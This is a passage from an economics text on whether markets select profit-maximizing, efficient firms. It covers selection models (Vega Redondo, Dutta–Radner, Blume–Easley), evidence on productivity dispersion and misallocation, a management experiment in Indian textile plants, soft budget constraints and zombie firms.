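At 4 units each, neither firm can earn more by changing its output alone. If Firm 1 makes 5, its profit falls by £1 and its rival's falls by £4. Both firms sell at the same price, so the firm that sells more earns more as long as that price is above the cost of a unit.

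Whether spite helps a firm survive depends on how much money firms need to stay open. If each firm pays £13 a year in rent, both can survive at 4 units each. If Firm 1 raises its output to 5, it clears £2 a year after rent, while Firm 2 loses £1 a year and closes when its savings run out. Firm 1 can then make 6 units, sell them at £6 and earn £36 a year before rent. A manager who foresaw this would have been maximizing long-run profit, but a firm that simply liked to outsell its rival would have done just as well. If the rent is £10, both firms survive, and Firm 1 earns £1 a year less than it would have at 4 units.

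Schaffer's result requires market power. In this market, the price is £4 if two firms each maximize profit, £1 if eleven do, and 12p if ninety-nine do. The competitive price is zero, so with many firms, maximizing profit leads to almost the same price as trying to beat rivals.

Imitation can have the same effect as spite. *The evolution of walrasian behavior* (Vega Redondo, 1996) models a fixed number of firms that choose how much to produce, tend to copy successful output levels, and occasionally experiment. In the long run, they all produce the competitive output, which is what each would choose if it took the market price as given.

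The table shows why. Starting from 4 units each, one firm tries 5 and earns more than its rival, so the rival copies it, and both end up earning £10. One of them then tries 6, and the same thing happens. If both firms make 5 and one tries 4, its profit rises from £10 to £12, but its rival's rises to £15, so the firm that tried 4 goes back to 5. Because each firm copies the more profitable one, both end up making 6 units and no profit.

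Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the result to other situations, including firms sharing a common resource. For example, the fishing boat with the largest catch usually earns the most, so the other boats copy it and together they overfish.

Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, found that Vega Redondo's result breaks down if firms' costs differ even slightly. Suppose Firm 1 pays nothing to produce, Firm 2 pays 10p a unit, and both make 6 units. If Firm 1 cuts its output to 5.9, the price rises to 10p, so Firm 1 earns 59p and Firm 2 only breaks even. Firm 2 then copies the cut, and output moves away from the competitive level. In theory, the firms spend some time at every outcome in which they all produce the same amount. But when Apesteguia and colleagues tested this in experiments,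 the competitive outcome still predicted the results well.

Selection can also favour collusion if firms have to match a standard set outside their own market. *Keeping up with the Joneses* (Dixon 2000) models an economy of many two-firm markets in which a firm must earn at least the economy's average profit in the long run. Suppose that in most markets each firm makes 4 units and earns £16, while in a few each makes 3 and earns £18. The higher profits raise the average, so the firms making 4 units fall short and have to change. A spiteful firm that earns £15 while its rival earns £12 beats the rival, but both are below average. Whether selection pushes these firms towards 3 units or 6 therefore depends on whether they have to match the economy's average or beat their own rival.

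### Paying owners and staying alive

A firm can also fail through bad luck even though it earns a good profit on average. In Dutta and Radner's model (*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, 1999), a firm's earnings vary at random and add to its capital. The entrepreneur decides how much to pay out to the owners, and the firm fails if its capital reaches zero. Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected total of these payouts, with later payments counting for less.

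Extra capital becomes less useful as a firm grows. Beyond a certain level, a pound kept in the firm is worth less to the owners than a pound paid out, so an entrepreneur who maximizes profit pays out everything above that level, and the firm's reserve never exceeds it. Given unlimited time, a run of losses long enough to use up that reserve is practically certain, so Dutta and Radner conclude that the maximizing firm is sure to fail eventually. A firm that steadily pays out less than it earns on average builds up an ever larger reserve and may never fail.

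Suppose a firm earns £1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of £2 million, and its owners discount future money at 5 per cent a year. In a simplified version of the model, in which the entrepreneur controls only the payouts, the firm is worth most to its owners if it keeps a reserve of about £8.4 million and pays out the rest. A firm that starts with a full reserve and follows this policy will last about 120 years on average, with about a 44 per cent chance of lasting a century and under a 2 per cent chance of lasting five centuries. A cautious firm that starts with the same reserve but pays out only £500,000 a year has about an 88 per cent chance of never failing, but it is worth only £9.4 million to its owners, against £20 million for the maximizing firm.

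Investors would prefer the maximizing firm, but Dutta and Radner argue that they may still finance the cautious one, because the best possible return on a project is often higher than what they can get elsewhere. The cautious firm is worth more than the £8.4 million put into it, so investors who ask for 5 per cent a year will accept it. If new firms of many kinds keep arriving, practically all the survivors will eventually be firms that did not maximize profit.

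However, "a long time" may mean thousands of years. If the owners discount at 1 per cent instead of 5, the best reserve rises to about £15 million, and the maximizing firm lasts roughly 4,000 years on average. Most listed companies will be taken over or closed for other reasons long before this process has much effect.

The result also depends on firms being unable to raise money cheaply once they run out. A firm with no cash that still earns £1 million a year on average is worth saving, but Dutta and Radner suggest that it goes bankrupt because refinancing is costly. A buyer could also take over the cautious firm for little more than £9.4 million and make it worth £20 million by changing its payout policy. Dutta and Radner say that allowing takeovers might or might not alter their results significantly.

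### When prices respond to selection

Nelson and Winter kept prices fixed in their model, but growing firms change the prices they face. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, worked out what happens when prices respond. In their basic model, firms cannot borrow, so a firm's capital is whatever its owner chooses to reinvest.

Friedman's claim is partly right. If two owners are equally patient, the one whose firm consistently earns a higher return drives out the other, so a firm that could have maximized profit but didn't is eliminated. But a more patient owner can win with a less efficient firm. Suppose one firm turns £1 of spending into £1.10 each year and its owner reinvests 88 per cent of that, while a less efficient firm makes £1.05 and its owner reinvests 95 per cent. The first firm's budget shrinks by about 3 per cent a year and the second's hardly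 changes, so the less efficient firm takes over.

Even if all owners are equally patient and all survivors maximize profit, the industry may not behave as standard theory predicts. Blume and Easley give an example with two goods that people use together, say cups and saucers. From each unit of materials, one firm makes one cup and a tenth of a saucer, while the other makes almost nothing but saucers. If the cup maker has too much capital, it makes too many cups, their price collapses and it loses money. The next year there are too few cups, and the saucer maker loses money instead. If customers are so unwilling to replace one good with the other that a 10 per cent change in relative price changes relative purchases by less than about 4 per cent, these swings never die out and the economy never settles on the right mix of cups and saucers.

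A second example counts more strongly against Friedman's argument. Two less efficient firms join the first two, and the original saucer maker can now make a few more cups. One of the newcomers makes 0.9 of a cup and 0.15 of a saucer from each unit of materials. Splitting the same materials 90 to 10 between the two original firms would give 0.905 of a cup and 0.19 of a saucer, which is more of both. But if customers are unwilling enough to substitute between cups and saucers, only the two inefficient firms remain in the long run. In simulations of a similar market, an efficient newcomer that started with a third of the capital lost all of it.

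Blume and Easley point out that the two efficient firms would have won if they had merged, because a single owner could have divided the capital sensibly between cups and saucers. So which methods survive depends partly on where the legal boundary of the firm lies. These examples are constructed, and assuming there is no capital market is drastic, since investors who foresaw a firm's loss the next year would not put money into it.

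Adding a capital market doesn't repair the selection argument. If investors can trade freely and all have correct expectations, nobody finances a firm that fails to maximize profit, so such firms never open and there are none for selection to remove. If investors disagree, some may finance badly run firms, which will last as long as their backers have money. Selection among firms then depends on whether markets remove investors who hold wrong beliefs.

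### Whether markets favour accurate beliefs

Suppose six years in ten are wet. Investors can buy claims that pay out if the next year is wet and claims that pay out if it is dry. Ann knows the odds and puts 60 per cent of her savings on wet. Bob thinks the odds are even and puts 50 per cent on each. If they save the same share of their wealth, the ratio of Ann's wealth to Bob's rises by 20 per cent after each wet year (0.6 divided by 0.5) and falls by 20 per cent after each dry one. Over ten years, six of them wet, the ratio rises by about 22 per cent.

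Ann's betting rule matters as much as her knowledge. If she knows the odds but likes risk and puts 75 per cent on wet, her wealth relative to Bob's falls by about 29 per cent over the same ten years, even though Bob is wrong about the weather. Blume and Easley proved a general version of this in 1992. Among investors who all save at the same rate, those who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, as Ann does when she bets 60 to 40, eventually hold all the wealth. If nobody follows that rule, the richest investors may not be the best forecasters.

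In the model of Sandroni (2000), *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, investors choose how much to save as well as how to bet. Among equally patient investors, those who predict accurately drive out those who don't. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that this holds for economies with complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible future event. Survival there depends only on patience and beliefs, not on taste for risk. People with wrong beliefs sell claims on events they think will never happen to buy claims on events they expect. Over a long enough period, the sequence of events that happens is one they considered practically impossible, so they have sold their claims on it.

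Someone who saves more can still end up richer than someone who forecasts better. If Ann goes back to betting 60 to 40 and saves 90 per cent of her wealth each year, while Bob saves 93 per cent, Bob ends up with nearly all the wealth because his extra saving more than makes up for his worse forecasts.

When markets are incomplete, investors with accurate beliefs can lose out to equally patient investors with inaccurate ones. Investors who are too optimistic about an asset push up its price. Someone who knows what it is worth may reasonably spend more now and save less, and Blume and Easley show that she can disappear from the market as a result while the optimists remain. Real markets are incomplete, since nobody can buy a claim on every event that might affect a bakery. A badly run firm may therefore keep its backers for a long time.

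Selecting the best forecaster can also make a market's forecasts worse. Suppose that Carol thinks 70 per cent of years are wet and Bob still thinks 50 per cent. Their average, 60 per cent, is exactly right, and a market in which they are equally rich will price claims about correctly. Bob's error does slightly less damage than Carol's, so he will very slowly take all her wealth, and the market's forecast will become worse. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that a market that selects the single most accurate investor loses the accuracy that comes from averaging opposite errors. It then looks for conditions that prevent this loss, by letting some investors take account of the market's consensus.

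### How much of Friedman's claim survives

In 1957 the economist Tjalling Koopmans responded to Friedman differently, arguing that if selection is the reason to believe in profit maximization, economists should model selection itself rather than the maximization it produces in some circumstances. Later models have done this, and none of them supports Friedman's claim in general.

Markets can remove firms that keep losing money, as long as nobody covers the losses. This claim is weaker than saying that surviving firms behave as if they maximized profit, but it is enough for many of economists' predictions, including Alchian's about how a rise in wages changes an industry.

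Knowing that firms have survived competition is not enough to predict how much labour they will use, how large a reserve they will keep or what they will charge. That depends on which methods firms have tried, whether they fund themselves from retained earnings or outside money, and how many rivals they have. A firm that has outlasted its competitors may be the most efficient in its industry, but it may also be overcautious, willing to give up profit to hurt its rivals, or owned by unusually patient people.

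## How strongly markets select firms

Markets remove inefficient firms slowly enough that plants with very different productivity compete in the same industry for years. Syverson (2004), in *Product Substitutability and Productivity Dispersion*, compared American plants within each of 443 narrowly defined manufacturing industries, using 1977 census data. In the average industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th percentile. With a different weighting of labour, machines and materials, the ratio was about 2.7.

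Differences between products don't fully explain this gap. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011) cites a gap of about 2 to 1 even among American makers of cement, block ice, white bread and oak flooring. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010), a survey of the research, cites ratios of more than 5 to 1 in China and India.

Some of the productivity gap between plants comes from measurement. Total factor productivity is the output that measured inputs don't explain, so a plant with unusually skilled staff looks more efficient than it is. Most data also record revenue, not quantities, so a plant that can charge high prices looks efficient too.

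Selection also depends on how long a lead lasts. Syverson reports that a plant's productivity lead in one year typically predicts a lead 60 to 80 per cent as large the next year. A figure of 70 per cent could mean that real leads fade by 30 per cent a year, leaving 17 per cent after five years. It could also mean that real leads never fade, but 30 per cent of the variance in measured productivity comes from accounting errors and passing luck. In that case, the average leader's measured lead would drop to 70 per cent of its original size the next year and stay there.

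Suppose half of an industry's firms start with a lead that makes them grow by 10 per cent a year while the rest do not grow. If the lead is permanent, the leading firms' market share rises from 50 to 87 per cent in twenty years. If the lead fades by 30 per cent a year, their share reaches only 58 per cent.

Productive firms survive more often than their less productive competitors. Syverson describes this finding as almost the same across countries, periods and industries. Economists dispute how strong the effect is.

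### Why inefficient plants keep their customers

Syverson (2004) argues that some high-cost plants stay in business because customers often can't switch suppliers easily. A distant ice factory may charge less, but transporting the ice costs too much. Other customers prefer a particular design or brand, or have dealt with the same supplier for years. A low-cost plant therefore can't attract everyone by cutting its price.

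In Syverson's model, an entrant pays a fee to enter and only then learns its production cost. It opens if it can cover its running costs, and firms keep entering until the expected profit just equals the fee. This sets a highest cost at which a plant can operate, which rises if customers become less sensitive to price.

Suppose that plants have no fixed running costs and that an entrant's cost per unit is equally likely to be anything up to £20. If plants can survive only with a unit cost of £10 or less, halving customers' sensitivity to price raises that limit to about £12.60. The survivors' average cost rises from £5 to £6.30, even though the distribution of entrants' costs hasn't changed.

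Syverson used several measures of how easily customers could switch suppliers, and found that industries where switching was easier had smaller productivity gaps between plants and a more productive typical plant. In an earlier study of ready-mixed concrete, which is costly to transport, he found the same pattern across local markets. When customers are reluctant to switch, β in the share equation is low and selection is slower.

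This explains how inefficient plants survive, but not why they don't improve, because the model assumes that plants can't change their costs. Syverson thinks the results would be similar if plants could pay to lower their costs, since those facing tougher competition would have more reason to do so.

### What the unequal use of workers and machines costs

When competition is slow to move workers and machines to the plants that can use them best, the economy produces less. If an extra worker adds £10 an hour to output at one plant and £20 at another, moving a worker from the first to the second raises total output by £10 an hour. Competition should cause such moves, because the second plant can afford higher wages.

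Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, found larger gaps of this kind in China and India than in the United States. They calculated that narrowing the gaps to American levels would raise manufacturing productivity by 30 to 50 per cent in China and 40 to 60 per cent in India. In lecture slides, Klenow (2022) attributes roughly half of China's productivity gap with the United States in 1998, and a third of India's in 1994, to this misallocation.

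Misallocation can also change over time. According to Klenow, Chinese manufacturing productivity grew by 6.2 per cent a year from 1998 to 2005, and better allocation contributed 2 points of that. In India, from 1987 to 1994, worsening allocation reduced growth by 1.8 points a year, and productivity hardly grew.

These estimates may be too high because measurement error can look like misallocation, as Rotemberg and White (2017) and Hsieh and Klenow themselves point out. If a clerk records only half of a plant's wage bill, the plant's workers seem twice as productive, and the calculation assigns more workers to that plant. Such errors would exaggerate the gains for India if they were more common in Indian data than in American data.

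Competition between firms couldn't remove all of these gaps. Klenow notes that much of the variation in value added per unit of capital in American manufacturing is between plants owned by the same firm. Only the head office can move capital between those plants, unless it sells one.

### Splitting an industry's productivity growth

Economists often measure selection by splitting an industry's productivity growth into four parts: improvement within firms, shifts of share between firms, entry, and exit. The parts always add up to the total, as they do in the Price equation, which the first two parts resemble. But economists can split the growth in more than one way, and the results can differ considerably.

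Consider four invented bakeries. Each one's share is its share of all the hours worked in the industry.

| Bakery | Share, year 1 | Loaves per hour, year 1 | Share, year 2 | Loaves per hour, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40% | 10 | 30% | 11 |
| South | 40% | 12 | 50% | 13 |
| East | 20% | 6 | closed | – |
| West | not yet open | – | 20% | 11 |
| Industry | 100% | 10 | 100% | 12 |

The industry's productivity rises by 2 loaves an hour. One widely used method, which Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan applied in 2001, compares the productivity of bakeries that open, close, or gain or lose market share with the industry's average in year 1. West makes 11 loaves an hour, above the average of 10, so its arrival counts as an improvement.

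Olley and Pakes (1996) split an industry's productivity in a single year into the simple average across firms and a covariance term, which is positive when more productive firms are also larger. In year 2, the simple average of North and South is 12 loaves, but their average weighted by hours is 12.25 because South is larger. The covariance term is therefore 0.25, whereas in year 1 it was zero because the two firms were the same size.

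Melitz and Polanec (2015) extended this to firms that open and close. They apply the Olley–Pakes split to continuing firms, those present in both years, then compare entrants with the continuing firms in year 2 and closing firms with them in year 1. West's 11 loaves are below the continuing firms' 12.25, so by this method its arrival lowers productivity.

| Part of the growth | 2001 method | Melitz and Polanec |
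|---|---|---|
| Improvement within bakeries | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Shift of share between bakeries | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Entry | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| Exit | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Total | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The 2001 method also has a fifth part, which is positive when the firms that gain share improve the most. It is zero here because North and South improved equally. With these figures, changes in who produces the bread account for 60 per cent of the growth under the first method and 50 per cent under the second. In an industry that is improving quickly, the first method overstates the contribution of new firms because it compares them with an average that is out of date by the time they open.

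The contribution attributed to entry also depends on the length of the comparison. If a bakery opens in the second year of a decade and then grows for eight years, a comparison of the first year with the last counts its whole contribution as entry. Yearly comparisons count most of it as growth or improvement by an existing firm.

Studies differ on how much selection contributes to productivity growth. According to Syverson's survey, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan showed that shifts towards more productive plants, including entry and exit, contributed substantially. In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (2013), Dosi, Moschella and colleagues found that learning within firms outweighed selection in the United States and Europe, and that large firms did most of the learning. This fits Andersen and Holm's observation that selection often accounts for a relatively small share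 of the change.

### Whether productive firms grow faster

A more direct test is to ask whether productive firms gain market share, either through lower prices or by reinvesting higher profits.

Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues (2010), in *Corporate performances and market selection*, tested both links on large samples of Italian and French industrial firms. More efficient firms earned higher profits year after year, but productivity and profitability were at most weakly related to growth. These results held across industries and in both countries. The researchers concluded that selection is much weaker than economists usually assume. The higher profits don't seem to make efficient firms expand, as in the earlier example where Firm C's owners took the profit out.

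Dosi and colleagues also found a weak relationship between productivity and growth in all the countries they studied. A recent improvement in a firm's relative productivity affected its growth more than its productivity level did. Selection was stronger among small and medium-sized firms.

These results count against strong selection, but low explanatory power alone would not, because luck mostly averages out across many firms. If random shocks as large as those in the three-firm example hit the industry in which half the firms have a lasting 10-point lead in growth, the lead would explain less than 3 per cent of the variance in a single year's growth. The half with the lead would still reach about 87 per cent of the market in twenty years. The strength of selection depends on how much faster productive firms grow and for how long.

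A productive firm may also have finished growing before the study begins. If a low-cost cement plant already supplies everyone within reach, its low cost explains its size and survival but does not make it grow this year. An improvement would widen the area it can supply, and it would grow for a while. This could be one reason Dosi and colleagues found that changes in productivity mattered more than levels. In such an industry, the Olley–Pakes covariance could be large even though productivity hardly predicted growth.

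According to *Firm Dynamics and Productivity*, studies commonly find that firms with high productivity for their industry are more likely to survive and grow, though the studies measure productivity in different ways. In slides on their study, Bottazzi and colleagues object that decompositions and comparisons of entering and exiting firms consider only one dimension of success. The market may reward productivity, profitability or something else.

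### Selling well and producing efficiently

Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, could separate efficiency from price because they studied industries with data on each producer's quantities and prices. They distinguished physical productivity, the quantity a plant makes per unit of input, from revenue productivity, the revenue it earns per unit of input.

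Suppose Hill Bakery makes 100 loaves from £90 of inputs and sells them at £1 each, while Station Bakery makes 80 loaves from the same inputs and sells them to commuters at £1.50. Hill earns £10 and Station earns £30. If rents rise by £15 for both, Hill loses money and Station doesn't. If Hill then closes, the market has removed the bakery that was less productive measured by revenue, even though it made more bread from the same inputs.

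Foster and colleagues found that markets select on profitability, and that differences in demand affected plants' survival more than differences in technical efficiency did. Efficiency still helped plants survive, but those with higher physical productivity tended to charge less, which hid part of their advantage in revenue data. If Hill goes from making 100 loaves to 110 with the same inputs, and cuts its price from £1 to 95p to sell them all, its physical productivity rises by 10 per cent but its revenue by only 4.5 per cent. Earlier studies based on revenue had therefore mixed the opposing effects of efficiency and demand on survival, and understated both.

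Young plants also charged less than established ones, so revenue-based estimates understate how much entry adds to an industry's efficiency. New plants tend to start small and grow slowly, even when they make standard products, largely because they build a customer base by selling. An efficient newcomer can therefore fail before enough customers know about it.

Station Bakery's advantage is its site, which rivals can't copy as they might a recipe. If the market mostly rewards sites and reputations, firms in an industry can fail at a high rate with little effect on how well the average firm works.

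### An experiment in Indian weaving plants

For reasons like Friedman's, many economists have doubted that bad management matters. On this view, practices that look bad are sensible responses to local conditions. An Indian factory might skip quality control, for example, because wages are so low that repairing defects is cheap.

Bloom and colleagues tested this in an experiment from 2008 to 2010. They offered 66 textile firms near Mumbai free advice from an international consulting firm, and 17 firms, with 28 plants between them, agreed to take part. All the plants received a month of diagnosis, and a randomly chosen group then received four months of intensive help with 38 standard practices, such as recording defects, tracking stock and maintaining looms to prevent breakdowns.

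Productivity in the treated plants rose by 11 per cent, and annual profits by an estimated $230,000. The changes cost less than $3,000 per firm, excluding the consulting, which would have cost about $250,000 at commercial rates. Even at that price, the extra profit would have covered about 90 per cent of the total cost within a year. In a later estimate from the same experiment, the first-year productivity gain was 17 per cent.

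The firms wouldn't show their accounts, so Bloom and colleagues used improvements in quality, stock and output to estimate profits. The sample of 28 plants was also small, although the researchers had about 100 weeks of data for each and used statistical tests suited to small samples. The extra attention probably doesn't explain the gains, because consultants visited the comparison plants too, though less often, and the improvements lasted for months after the intensive help ended.

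Information was the main obstacle before the experiment. About 15 per cent of the practices were missing because the firms had never heard of them, and another 45 per cent or so because owners wrongly thought they wouldn't be profitable. Many owners said that their quality was as good as that of other local firms, which was true, but those firms' quality was also low. Alchian expected managers to learn by copying successful firms, but copying doesn't help when all the firms they can see have the same weakness.

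Once owners accepted that a practice would be profitable, the most common remaining obstacles were a habit of putting off decisions and their own shortage of time, as they already worked 68 hours a week on average. Lack of money was not the problem, since the firms had invested an average of $880,000 over two years, often in new machines or factories.

The practices spread easily within firms, with owners copying them to plants the consultants were not advising. The market did little to make up for their slow spread between firms, because well-managed firms had trouble expanding and badly managed ones faced little outside competition.

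In the policy brief *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom (2011) blames the lack of outside competition on 50 per cent tariffs on Chinese imports and restrictions on foreign ownership. Bloom also blames the courts, because fraud was so hard to prosecute that owners were reluctant to give outside managers much power. As a result, many of India's best-managed firms could grow only as far as the family could supervise. All the directors in the 17 firms were family members.

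Better management eased this limit. Daily records of stock, quality and output made theft by a plant manager easier to detect, so owners delegated more. In a typical treated plant, the owner visited three times a week instead of every day and let the manager hire weavers. Within three years, the treated firms had opened more plants. The new practices had begun to make these firms grow, and a market would favour such practices in this way if the firms using them could expand.

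### A weaker response in the United States

Rich countries with better courts also have large productivity gaps between firms, and in the United States the link between a firm's productivity and its growth has weakened. In *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020) considered two possible reasons why American jobs move between businesses less than they used to. Businesses may now face smaller shocks to their productivity, which would leave less reason for jobs to move, or they may respond less to shocks of the same size.

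Decker and colleagues found that productivity shocks had become more varied across businesses, which should have made more jobs move between them. But each business's employment had become less responsive to its productivity, and this explained a significant part of the decline in job movement.

This weaker response corresponds to a lower φ in the share equation. If φ halved, the variance of costs would have to double for average cost to fall as fast as before. Decker and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the weaker response has held back productivity growth across the American economy.

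## Market power, bailouts and soft budget constraints

Weaker competition may be one reason why American businesses now respond less to their own productivity. A firm with market power can charge well above its costs without losing many customers. Suppose the only cement works in a valley sells a sack for £14 and spends £11 making it, although it could make one for £8. It earns £3 a sack, so it doesn't need to cut the £3 of avoidable cost, which economists call slack. Because it makes a profit, the works can stay inefficient for decades without a bailout.

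A bailout keeps a firm going after it has made losses. Expecting a bailout also changes what managers do while the firm is still solvent, before any public money has been spent.

### Slack and competition

The owners of the cement works would rather earn £6 a sack than £3, so managers' slack lasts only if the owners cannot detect it or cannot easily replace the managers. This would explain why Giroud and Mueller found that weaker takeover threats hurt firms' performance only in uncompetitive industries.

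The iron ore mines around the Great Lakes had faced almost no foreign competition for about a century when Brazilian producers began offering much cheaper ore in Chicago in the early 1980s. The economist James Schmitz found that output per worker in the American and Canadian mines, which had hardly changed in the previous decade, then doubled within a few years. Most of the improvement came from changes in working practices, such as an end to overstaffing. In nearly all the similar cases that Thomas Holmes and Schmitz reviewed in *Competition and Productivity* (2010), productivity also rose when competition increased. Improvement at the surviving plants, which counts as transmission in the Price equation, often accounted for most of the gain.

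Matthew Backus reached a similar conclusion in *Why Is Productivity Correlated With Competition?* (2020), which studied ready-mixed concrete, one of the industries Syverson had used to argue for selection. Backus found no evidence that competitive local markets removed more of the unproductive plants or moved more demand to the productive ones. Instead, competition seemed to make individual plants more productive. If this holds in other industries, market power lowers productivity mainly by taking pressure off managers, and less by affecting which firms survive.

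Economists disagree about whether market power has grown. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated in *The Rise of Market Power* (2020) that the average markup of listed American firms, the gap between price and the cost of one more unit, rose from 21 per cent in 1980 to 61 per cent by 2016. James Traina objected that their main measure leaves out spending on marketing and management, which has grown, and found only a modest rise after including it. Steve Bond and colleagues questioned whether markups can be estimated at all from company accounts, because these record revenue and not quantities.

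High markups are also a poor measure of slack. In the three-firm example, Firm C has the highest markup because it has the lowest costs. De Loecker and colleagues found that much of the rise in average markups came from high-markup firms gaining market share, which could mean that low-cost firms were outcompeting others.

### Subsidizing the costliest firm

A subsidy weakens selection even when every firm faces strong competition. In the three-firm example, average cost falls by 6.1p in the first round without a subsidy. If a government pays Firm A, which has the highest costs, £1 for every unit it sells, A can compete as if its costs were £9, and the average that determines who gains share drops from £9.30 to £8.80.

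| Firm | Unit cost | Cost after subsidy | Share before | Share after, no subsidy | Share after, with subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £10 | £9 | 0.500 | 0.465 | 0.490 |
| B | £9 | £9 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| C | £8 | £8 | 0.200 | 0.226 | 0.216 |

Each of A's units still uses £10 of labour and materials, whoever pays for them. The industry's average full cost falls by 2.6p, from £9.30 to £9.274, compared with 6.1p without the subsidy. The subsidy also makes B lose share, although B's costs are below the average. After ten rounds, C has 40 per cent of the market instead of 52 per cent, and average cost is £8.98 instead of £8.65. With a subsidy of £2 a unit, A would gain share and average cost would rise by 0.9p in the first round.

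These figures assume that A's own costs stay the same. Suppose A's managers would have saved 10p a unit for fear of losing customers, and the subsidy removes that fear. The industry then loses another 4.9p a unit on average, because A has 49 per cent of the market. This is more than the 3.5p it loses through weaker selection.

### Why lenders rescue bad projects

The Hungarian economist János Kornai described this change in behaviour in 1979 and 1980, in work on the socialist economies of eastern Europe. A firm has a soft budget constraint if it has good reason to expect someone to cover its losses. Managers of state-owned firms knew that the government would do so, so they paid little attention to profit. A firm with a hard budget constraint has to close if it keeps spending more than it earns.

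Most explanations of soft budgets were political, for example that governments wanted to avoid unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that a lender who cares only about profit can end up doing the same thing. With invented figures, their argument runs as follows:

1. A bank lends £1 million to an entrepreneur without knowing whether the project is good or poor. A good project finishes in a year and returns £1.4 million. A poor one needs a second year and a second £1 million.
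2. After a year, the poor project has produced nothing. If the bank stops now, it loses the £1 million it has lent.
3. If the bank lends another £1 million, the project will return £1.5 million after the costs of supervising it. The second loan gains £0.5 million, so the bank makes it, although the project as a whole loses £0.5 million.
4. An entrepreneur with a poor project benefits from finishing it, perhaps through a salary and a better reputation, but would be worse off starting it and having to stop. She applies for the first loan because she expects to get the second.

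The bank would do better if it could promise never to make second loans. Suppose seven out of ten applicants have good projects. The bank earns £2.8 million from those seven and loses £1.5 million on the other three. If the three believed the bank would refuse them a second loan, they would not apply, and the bank would keep the whole £2.8 million. But once a poor project is under way, keeping the promise would cost the bank £0.5 million, and the entrepreneurs know it.

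In Dewatripont and Maskin's solution, the first bank has no money left, so a second bank has to make the second loan. The second bank cannot see how well the first has supervised the project. Suppose that a poor project pays £2.85 million if it succeeds, and that careful supervision costs the bank £0.61 million and gives the project a 74 per cent chance of success. These figures produce the return of £1.5 million in step 3. The second bank would need £1.35 million of the payoff from a success to break even. The first bank would then gain less from success, so it would supervise less, and the chance of success might drop to 60 per cent. The second bank would foresee this and ask for £1.67 million, which would weaken supervision further. If the cost of supervision rises steeply enough, as it does in this example, no share satisfies both banks, so poor projects get no second loan and their owners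 do not apply for the first.

A single state lender is at the other extreme. Dewatripont and Maskin point out that it can print money, so it never runs out of funds. It may also count benefits that a private bank would ignore. Suppose finishing a project would take another £1 million, return only £0.9 million to the lender and be worth £0.2 million to the entrepreneur. A state that counted her gain as well as its own would fund it.

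A soft budget constraint affects selection before any firm is at risk of failing, because it leads people with poor projects to start firms they would not otherwise have started. It therefore increases the number of bad firms while weakening the market's ability to remove them.

### Zombie firms

A zombie firm stays in business even though its profits have not covered its interest payments for several years. The term became common in economics through research on Japan, where share and land prices had collapsed in the early 1990s. *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008) describes large banks that used sham loan restructurings to keep insolvent borrowers in business.

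In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a bank makes a second loan because that loan is profitable. A bank may also lend to hide a loss. Suppose a bank has £8 million of capital, and regulators require at least £6 million. One borrower owes it £5 million but would yield only £2 million in a liquidation. Liquidating the borrower would cost the bank £3 million and put it below the minimum. If it lends the borrower another £200,000 to pay the interest, it can keep recording the old loan at its full value. Japan's regulators could have stopped this kind of lending, but Caballero and colleagues report that in 1997, at least five years after the bad loans had become a recognized problem, the Ministry of Finance was still insisting that the banks would need no public money.

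Zombie firms also harm firms that receive no support. They keep workers and customers they would normally lose, which reduces healthy firms' profits and discourages them from entering or investing. Caballero and colleagues found that industries with many zombies created and destroyed fewer jobs and were less productive. An increase in zombies reduced investment and employment growth at the other firms in the industry and widened the productivity gap between zombies and those firms. In Nelson and Winter's terms, a low-cost firm has less profit to fund its growth when its high-cost rivals stay open.

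The problem has spread beyond Japan. In *Corporate zombies*, Banerjee and Hofmann counted unprofitable firms with low stock-market values among listed non-financial companies in 14 advanced economies. The share of such firms rose from 4 per cent in the late 1980s to 15 per cent in 2017. In *The walking dead?*, Adalet, Andrews and Millot (2018) instead defined zombies as old firms with persistent difficulty paying interest, and found that they had become more common and tied up more resources since the mid-2000s. The working-paper version reports that in industries where zombies held more resources, the typical healthy firm invested and hired less, capital moved less readily to productive firms, and young firms found it harder to enter and grow.

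Such comparisons cannot fully separate the harm zombies do from the conditions that produce them. In an industry that is losing customers to imports, more firms struggle to pay interest and the healthy ones invest less, even if the zombies do no harm. Adalet and colleagues controlled for the business cycle, but an industry can decline for decades.

Weak banks are one cause of zombies and low interest rates are probably another. *The rise of zombie firms*, from the Bank for International Settlements, found that lower rates tend to raise the share of zombies. Lower rates reduce the pressure on firms to restructure or close, although they also make interest easier to pay. A firm that earns £600,000 and owes £10 million can pay its interest at 4 per cent but not at 8. The OECD's *The walking dead* (2017) also links zombies to weak insolvency law and to support for small firms that continues after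 the crisis it was meant for. Changing the law can help. *Fear the walking dead*, a later OECD paper, found that lower barriers to exit and restructuring improved the removal of zombies and encouraged the most productive of them to restructure.

### When patience and rescue help

Of the zombies that Banerjee and Hofmann followed, about 25 per cent left the market and 60 per cent stopped being zombies. A rule that closed every zombie at once would therefore have closed many firms that later became profitable. However, *Corporate zombies* (2022), the published version, found that recovered zombies were likely to relapse and performed worse than firms that had never been zombies.

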